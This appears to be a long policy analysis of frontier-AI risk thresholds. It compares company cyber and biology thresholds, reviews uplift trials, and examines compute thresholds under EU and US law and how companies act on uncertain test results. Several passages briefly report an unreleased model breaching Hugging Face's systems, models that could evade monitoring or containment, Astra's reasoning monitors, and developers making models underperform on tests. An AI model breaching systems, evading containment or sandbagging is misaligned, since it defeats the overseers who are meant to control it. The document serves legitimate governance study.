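| Amazon | A moderately skilled person can discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft, High | A person of low to medium skill gets meaningful uplift with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person gets meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws, or an expert team can use new strategies against hardened targets |
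| Anthropic (July 2026) | None |

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described a worrying level of cyber ability but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues point out that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the cyber category without settling what the threshold should be, although the company still tests its models for cyber skills. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold either.

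Anterola and colleagues also observe that a single model can reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google's threshold. OpenAI's wording describes what the model can do, while Google's describes how much harm would follow.

Suppose a model can break into a reasonably well-defended company network from start to finish without help. It automates a whole operation against a hardened target, so it is High under OpenAI's wording regardless of what criminals would do with it. To apply Google's wording, somebody has to estimate what they would do. Suppose ransom gangs already have enough ways to break in but too few ways to launder money, so they make only 200 extra attempts a year. If a quarter succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the added harm is $50 million a year. Google does not define "severe scale", but if it means something like a billion dollars, the model is far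 below the threshold. If the gangs solve their laundering problem and make 20,000 extra attempts a year, the added harm becomes $5 billion and the same model is over the threshold.

Conversely, a model might add a great deal of expected harm without clearly reaching High if it made skilled criminals several times more productive but automated nothing from start to finish. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the High threshold as vague and argues that AI could give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates their work. OpenAI could reply that automation follows the word "including" in the threshold's wording, so other ways of removing a bottleneck also count. But then the threshold depends on what counts as a bottleneck, which the framework does not define.

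Google's wording is better targeted but harder to apply, so in practice Google needs a proxy for expected harm. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, its cyber risk modelling focuses on how much a model, as part of a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Cost is a closer proxy for harm than a test score, because cheaper attacks are likely to be more frequent, but it is still a measure of capability. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying that this model had reached the cyber alert threshold but did not give the uplift required for the critical level. To dispute that, an outsider would need Google's estimate of how much uplift would lead to severe harm, which the sentence in the framework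 does not include.

### What trials with people have found

All these thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's skill is some evidence of the harm people could do with it. Biology is the best field for testing this assumption, because researchers have measured the same broad set of skills in models working alone, in people working at a computer and in people at a laboratory bench.

The most demanding trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In this preregistered study, run between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices either to use large language models or to rely on the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from genetic material. Only four people with a model (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks.

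Results on the separate tasks look slightly better for the models, with the AI group doing better on four of the five. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with a model also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

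*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them effectively.

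| Task | Result with AI, as a multiple of the result without |
|---|---|
| Practical virology questions (best models alone, compared with human experts) | 2.4 |
| Biology problems on a computer (novices) | 4.16 |
| Written weapons-related protocols (Anthropic's trials) | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| A typical laboratory task (novices) | About 1.4, possibly no benefit |
| The full laboratory sequence (novices) | 0.8, from nine successes in all |

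The rows use different scores, models and people, so the multiples are only roughly comparable. Still, they show a plausible pattern, in which the advantage is largest when the work consists of finding and combining information and smaller when someone has to carry it out by hand. A company that based its threshold only on the benchmark, a written test on which a model can outscore virologists, would have overestimated what novices could do with the models of mid-2025.

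The laboratory result is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but weak evidence about anything else. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The range for a typical task includes uplift of more than twofold, which many people would call significant. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, and later participants may be better at using models.

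Anthropic had switched on its stronger protections in May 2025, a month before the trial began. On this evidence, the company acted before its models gave novices a large practical advantage. Acting early does some harm, because filters aimed at weapons makers also get in the way of ordinary biologists. But acting too late would do far more, and a company can't wait for a laboratory trial of every model. The trial is a reason to treat benchmark-based alarms as provisional, and to repeat such trials often enough to know how early the alarms go off.

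### What skill leaves out

Even a perfect uplift study would estimate only the chance of success, which is one of the three factors in the previous section's formula for expected harm, and it would do so only for some stages of an attack. Intent, materials, defences and access determine much of what the study doesn't measure.

*Intent.* A capability threshold, like Meta's levels, does not account for how many people would try to cause the harm. Volunteers in a trial try to succeed because the researchers asked them to. Outside the trial, few people want to release a pathogen, but many already want to commit cybercrime because it is profitable.

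Harm can also occur when no user intends it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thresholds about helping a malicious novice are not designed for such incidents. The cyber entry in OpenAI's framework does mention models that could get past the company's own monitoring and containment. But the framework requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misaligned models mainly for large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said that the company would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It also gave early evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical cyber threshold, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed.

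*Materials.* A would-be weapons maker needs a laboratory, equipment and dangerous starting materials. The Forum warns that information alone may not get people past these obstacles, which is one reason it treats crossing its common threshold as a prompt to assess further. A cybercriminal needs little more than a computer. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Because cybercrime has fewer physical obstacles, skill is in this respect a better proxy for harm in cyber than in biology.

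*Defences.* Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, hospitals can detect outbreaks, and software firms can repair flaws before attackers use them. Many of these defences don't depend on AI developers, as the Forum notes, and they can change while the model stays the same. If firms repaired flaws twice as fast, a given level of cyber skill would lead to less damage, and a threshold written for slower repairs would be too strict.

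*Access.* A capability threshold also ignores how the company releases the model, which the exposure factor in the previous section was meant to capture.

Companies return to some of these factors after a model crosses the threshold. To decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what similar models from other companies can do, and how often related harm has occurred and how severe it was. This division of labour is sensible because evaluators can test a capability without first estimating how many terrorists there are, and the company can then consider the conditions in which the model will be used.

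It also postpones the hardest judgements until a finished model is waiting for release. Google considers past incidents, but a clean record is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody could previously build, which is where the threshold matters most. Google also compares its model with other companies' models, so the accepted risk can again creep up as the baseline moves. It allows itself to accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

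### Precise or flexible wording

A company can write these thresholds precisely or leave itself room to interpret them. Magic's policy has one of the most precise cyber thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, a model crosses it if, among other things, it makes discovering unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. A model can also cross it by giving a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure after three months and $1 million of computing. Critics can dispute a specific figure like the factor of ten more easily than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", because nobody outside the company knows what the phrase means.

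Anthropic's 2023 policy was relatively precise and specified evaluations in advance. It required evaluators to use 1% of the model's training compute to draw out the model's abilities, and to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines more computing with better methods. The October 2024 rewrite removed these figures and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement that the company make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

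SaferAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* (2024) argues that Anthropic replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions, which made the company harder to hold to account. If a company chooses the test after it has seen the model, it can choose one that the model will fail, which keeps the model below the threshold, and outsiders will have no earlier commitment to compare the test with.

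Anthropic replied that fixed tests go out of date, and that they may miss new risks or be triggered long before a model is dangerous. The company's most accurate tests changed so often that getting its board to approve each one in advance was impractical. Its own experience gives the argument some support, because it sometimes had to bend the policy to test its models well. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, using the time to improve them. In one field it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict such margins with confidence.

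The early threshold for autonomy is another example. Anthropic first planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. By 2024 it had concluded that this ability, at the level described, did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further testing. If it had been strictly bound by the original text, it would have spent effort on safeguards it no longer thought the danger warranted.

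These are good reasons to replace particular tests but much weaker reasons to publish none, and Anthropic has since moved further toward publishing none. In version 3.4, the company says it can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore be very different from another's. Its preferred remedy is for outside bodies to judge the arguments, but few such bodies exist.

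A threshold can combine a general description of the danger with specific, dated tests. The description can stay in place for years, and the company can change the tests whenever better ones appear, provided that it publishes each test and its pass mark before it sees the results. Keeping the old versions public would let outsiders see whether the company tends to change pass marks when a model is about to cross them.

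Anthropic has already done part of this by setting a 2x warning threshold for its weapons-protocol trials in advance, though it did not write the figure into the policy itself. But trials that small can't distinguish Opus 4.5's result of 1.97x from 2x, so the threshold alone was not precise enough. Anthropic would also have needed to state beforehand how many people it would test and what it would do if the range of uncertainty included the threshold.

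## Using training compute to decide which models to examine

Capability tests take weeks and need specialists, so nobody can run them in full on every new model. Governments and companies need an easy way to choose which models to test, and most have used training compute.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text that they have cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

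C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only the active ones.

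The rule leaves out some operations, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compares the rule with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole run would take about 67 days and pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold on day 18. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which xAI had by July 2024, would pass 10²⁵ operations in three days and 10²⁶ in a month.

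Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. They report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but not to separate the two imaginary models above, which differ by only a third. A developer could also avoid the EU's rules by stopping training at 16 trillion tokens instead of 20, and the model would be only slightly less capable.

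People disagree more about which operations to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it many times. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. The paper's advice was sensible in 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to later training to improve its reasoning. Leaving out a fifth of the compute matters little when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but counting only pre-training would miss most of the compute if later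 training came to use more than pre-training.

### The legal lines

| Law | Line | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
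| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report at release and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Duties close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notice to the government, test results, a report on the security of the weights | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

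A model can cross any of these thresholds without being banned. In the EU, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. They exempt narrow models from the lower threshold, so the rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

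*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties on providers by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The EU's compute threshold dates from the end of 2023. France and Germany pushed for a higher one in 2025 to spare local firms, according to the news service MLex, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, by delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it had still not committed to doing so. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, the amendments did not roll back anything already in force. Under California's law, a state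 department must advise each year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

### How many models cross them

Developers rarely publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. By about mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶) were above 10²⁶.

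For later dates there are only forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) expects 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Steady growth from 33 in mid-2025 to that total would put the count at about 60 at the end of 2026. A reasonable guess for December 2026 is therefore 60 models above the EU's line and 30 above the American ones, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The EU figure is probably too low, since Bertuzzi wrote of tens of models passing that line within months.

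Assessors have to spend time on each of these models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so that the regulator could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's projection is right, 10²⁶ is already too low to single out so few.

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips and the money in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main run that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and the run then takes two to six months. A regulator can therefore learn of a model well before anyone can test it, which no capability threshold allows.

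Compute is also easy to calculate. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10²⁵ run cost about $7 million in 2024, and those for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million.

Training compute is useful for choosing which models to examine only because it is related to danger, through what researchers call scaling laws. As developers use more compute, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way, and models with lower loss tend to do better on other tasks. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores alone to estimate the compute of models whose compute was already known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small given that the legal thresholds are ten times apart. But Epoch AI fitted the relationship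 to models of similar efficiency, and it declined to use the method for models that reason at length before answering.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it depends on three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They think cruder measures should have less burdensome and less final consequences, so they conclude that a compute threshold should only be an initial filter. Models that cross it are tested further, and the results determine which safeguards they need. American environmental regulators use a similar process for polluted sites. They first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and do a full risk assessment only if it does.

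If crossing a compute threshold only triggers tests, the developer wastes some money when a harmless model crosses it. The most serious objections to compute thresholds are about dangerous models that stay below them, because the regulator may never examine those models. Milder consequences for crossing the threshold don't solve that problem.

The numbers that providers declare may also be false. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter of November 2026 whose signatories point out that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to check claims such as compute use. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the parameter and hardware estimates, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their stated compute. Records from cloud companies would be stronger evidence, but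 about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

### Models that slip under the line

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, she argued that nobody knows with much confidence how compute relates to risk and that the relationship is changing fast, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to make anyone safer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised her case for policymakers. Cohere has a stake in the debate because it sells AI models and would have to comply with such rules.

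One of Cohere's main pieces of evidence against compute thresholds is that small models often beat large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. The example does count against compute thresholds, because the better model used less compute, but it is much weaker evidence than the models' names suggest. The names give the number of parameters, and Meta trained its smaller model on far more text. Llama-3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but, by the rule of six, took about a fifth of the compute (7 × 10²³ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁴).

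Developers keep finding training methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, with an uncertainty range from a little under twofold to about fivefold. The present rate is less certain because the experiments needed to measure it at the frontier are prohibitively expensive, as Erben and colleagues note.

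If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs only L / gᵗ of compute to match a model trained at the threshold L. The table applies this formula to the EU's threshold, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute that matches a 10²⁵ model of December 2023 by December 2026 | Time for the line to become ten times too high |
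|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 8 × 10²² | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 10²² | 1 year |

At a threefold gain, a developer could now reproduce the abilities that worried the EU's legislators with a twenty-seventh of the compute, so the threshold has become too high to catch models with those abilities. It has also become too low to pick out the newest models, because the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year.

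Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. The EU's threshold would have had to rise 4.5-fold a year, to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026, to keep its place relative to the frontier. It would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by then to keep covering models with the abilities of 2023. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,500, so one threshold cannot serve both purposes.

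Erben and colleagues set the threshold at the frontier, which is the better choice. New dangers are likely to appear first in the largest models, and a threshold low enough to catch older abilities would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless. By the time an ability reaches small models, regulators should know what to test for and can use other powers, such as the Commission's power to designate a model, though that helps only if somebody notices the model.

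DeepSeek's R1 shows how capable a model can be below the EU's compute threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later training brought the total to about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. In January 2025, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons, one level below the rating that would have barred its release. This doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous, but anyone could download a model with reasoning ability comparable to o1's, and neither the European nor the American threshold would have prompted anyone to examine it.

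In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes much less compute than learning the same skills from raw text. DeepSeek released six such models along with R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. A compute threshold can still help, because the large model usually has to exist first and may be above the threshold. If it is, regulators know that the ability exists, though they may not know who has copied it.

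Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That can be enough to remove a model's refusals or to specialise it in a dangerous subject. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than about a third of the original compute, so nearly all fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The practical answer is to examine the original model more thoroughly. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to fine-tune a model themselves before deciding what it can do, which covers much of what a later user could add.

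*Compute spent on answers.* A model can also perform better by using more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at length or producing many answers and choosing the best, and this isn't counted as training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold for developers, since the extra compute is used after release. That argument was more convincing when users supplied the technique, but developers now train models to reason at length. The effect of that training can be measured by testing the model, but not by counting training operations.

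General compute thresholds fit specialised scientific models worst. Evo 2, a DNA model released by the Arc Institute in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. Researchers later used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked. Those viruses are harmless to people, but the ability to design viruses that infect humans would be among the most dangerous a model could have.

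The EU's rules would probably not apply to Evo 2 at any size, because it does not generate language, images or video. The revoked American order would have covered it under its threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. Setting a lower compute threshold for each dangerous field is a sensible remedy, though regulators would have to identify those fields in advance.

### Effective compute inside companies

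Companies have used increases in compute to decide when to retest their own models. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold rise.

Effective compute reflects both the amount of compute used and the efficiency of the method, so it rises fourfold if a company doubles its compute and also finds a method that is twice as efficient. Researchers measure it by estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the new model's performance.

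A trigger like this doesn't go out of date the way a legal threshold does, because it compares each model with the last one tested. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and rises fourfold about every seven months. Anthropic's old safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase, was meant to exceed the fourfold increase between tests, so that a model that passed with the full margin should not have been able to reach the danger level before the next test.

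Effective compute suits a company better than a regulator. Heim and Koessler regard it as a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, and two companies could easily get different figures for the same model. Measurement errors matter less within one company, because they only make a test happen earlier or later.

Even there, compute was not enough by itself, since fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without a new training run. Anthropic therefore also tested every three months, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The October 2024 policy kept the fourfold rise as one sign that a model had become notably more capable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this scheme with Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic can update the reports between the regular dates when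 an individual model warrants it.

The change matters little to outsiders, because they could not observe effective compute and so could never tell when a test was due. But the company has given up a useful automatic reminder to test during training. A report on deployed models comes later, when stopping or changing course is harder.

### Lines on money, users and test scores

Regulators could replace compute with several other quantities, or add them to it.

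| Line on | What it would catch that a compute line misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | Little, since it measures nearly the same thing | The line shifts as chips get cheaper, and it is unclear which costs to include |
| Developer's total spending or revenue | Small, distilled and specialised models from a large company | Dangerous models from small companies |
| Number of users | Older models on which many people rely | Dangerous models with few users, and models not yet released |
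| Benchmark scores | Efficient models with unusual abilities | Available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform |
| Compute relative to the largest known run | New frontier models, year after year | Developers can't know the line when they plan a run |

Erben and colleagues see little advantage in a threshold based on the cost of a training run. The price per operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a threshold in dollars would need adjusting for prices as well as for efficiency. There is also no agreement on whether the total should include salaries and failed experiments.

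Another expert study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a threshold based on the number of users as a complement to compute, because some risks arise when many people depend on a model, however advanced it is. That is a good reason to monitor a popular chatbot for errors and bias. A user threshold is of little use for weapons risks, because one user may be enough to cause harm.

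A regulator might use a moving compute threshold, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok-3's training compute, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. It would rise as the largest runs grew, without new legislation, but the leading company could change everyone else's obligations by announcing a larger run or keeping quiet about it.

The most serious alternative is a threshold based on the developer instead of the model. In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested basing it on a company's spending on AI research and development. A company that spends billions would then have to manage the risks of every model it makes, including those that a compute threshold would miss, and couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its work into smaller training runs. Accountants already audit R&D spending, unlike FLOP counts.

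The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost over $5 million, an unusual attempt to keep distillation from becoming a loophole. California combines its compute threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, so that only large companies have to publish a framework.

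A threshold based on company spending can miss an efficient newcomer. DeepSeek put the chip time for the final training of R1's base model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and hardware purchases. A company that spent that little in total would fall below any spending threshold meant for giants, whatever its model could do. A spending threshold is therefore better for deciding which companies need a permanent safety programme than for finding every model worth testing. A compute threshold can still flag a small developer's large training run with less work than testing the model, but only testing will identify a capable model that a small developer trained efficiently.

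## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators test the model on a sample of tasks, usually within a few weeks, and may not draw out its full abilities. A company therefore has to decide what it will do when the results are uncertain.

### Two rules for acting on uncertain evidence

Under a proof rule, a company strengthens its safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out rule, it strengthens them unless the evidence shows that the model has not crossed it. Both rules would lead to the same decision if tests were perfect.

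In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has crossed the biology threshold. Its test catches 80% of models that have crossed and wrongly flags 20% of those that have not. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models like this one.

| | Test flags the model | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not crossed | 140 | 560 | 700 |
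| Share that crossed | 63% | 10% | 30% |

A model that passes the test still has about a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold (60 ÷ 620), and a flagged model has a 63% chance. Suppose the company acts under its proof rule only if it is 95% confident that the model has crossed, and under its rule-out rule unless the chance is below 5%. Neither test result meets either standard, so the company does nothing under the proof rule and acts under the rule-out rule, whatever the test finds.

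Further tests help if their errors are independent. A second pass would lower the chance that the model has crossed the threshold to 2.6%, which is enough to rule it out. Proving that it has crossed would take three flags in a row, which would raise the chance to 96.5%. But tests often err for the same reason, such as giving the model too little time, and then a second pass adds little evidence.

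How sure a company should be that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards depends on the cost of the safeguards, c, and the harm they would prevent if it has, H. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, the safeguards are worth their cost when p × H > c, or p > c ÷ H. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the company should act at any probability above 2%, and so even when the model has passed the test. If the harm is only twice the cost, the company should wait until the test flags the model. Nobody knows H precisely, but the formula shows why a company might need only weak evidence to add a filter but much stronger evidence to halt development.

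The rule-out rule works poorly when no available test can rule out a crossing. The company then has to apply its safeguards to every new model, and the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biology threshold

Anthropic followed the rule-out rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices make weapons. It switched on stronger protections as a precaution, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. These protections include classifiers that screen conversations, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for the weights.

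The choice of rule mattered because Opus 4 had fallen short of the twofold warning sign in Anthropic's weapons-protocol trial, so a company that waited for proof would have left the protections off. The later laboratory trial suggests that Anthropic acted early, but the decision was still sound because the protections were already built and the burden of using them was small compared with the harm at stake.

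The company could lift a precaution of this kind if better evidence showed that the model was harmless. In practice the precaution tends to stay, because each new model is more capable and harder to prove harmless. Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve these protections.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI faced a similar decision about cyberattacks with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human help. The company came to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

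OpenAI tightened security around the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors check the model's written reasoning and can alert a security team to interrupt risky activity. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests.

A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt further development, but on 7 August the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. In effect, it applied the rule-out rule to security and the proof rule to a full halt. The cost formula supports this division, since stopping all work on a flagship model costs far more than moving it into an isolated environment. But the partial pause was safe only if the new controls could contain a Critical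 model, and OpenAI was still putting some of them in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed the preliminary result, and the company has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had to base its case for release on the safeguards because it could not argue that the model was below the threshold.

The rule-out rule was most useful before then. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached Hugging Face's systems, so a model with strong cyber skills could do damage even before release. If OpenAI had waited for a firm rating, its staff would have kept using Astra under the older, weaker controls.

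### A threshold on the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to judge than either of these, because part of it concerns the speed of a whole company's progress. It applies to AI systems that could do all the work of large, leading research teams, or speed that work up dramatically, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it expects to suit its models best. Faster AI research could also soon speed up work in the other fields.

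There are two ways to cross the threshold. Substitution requires that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Acceleration requires that the company observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. For acceleration, it must also be plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or chips, is a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

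A footnote in the policy explains the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much compute and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

Doubling the pace of progress requires a large change in research. In a normal year, compute and methods each contribute a threefold gain, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of normal progress on methods in one year.

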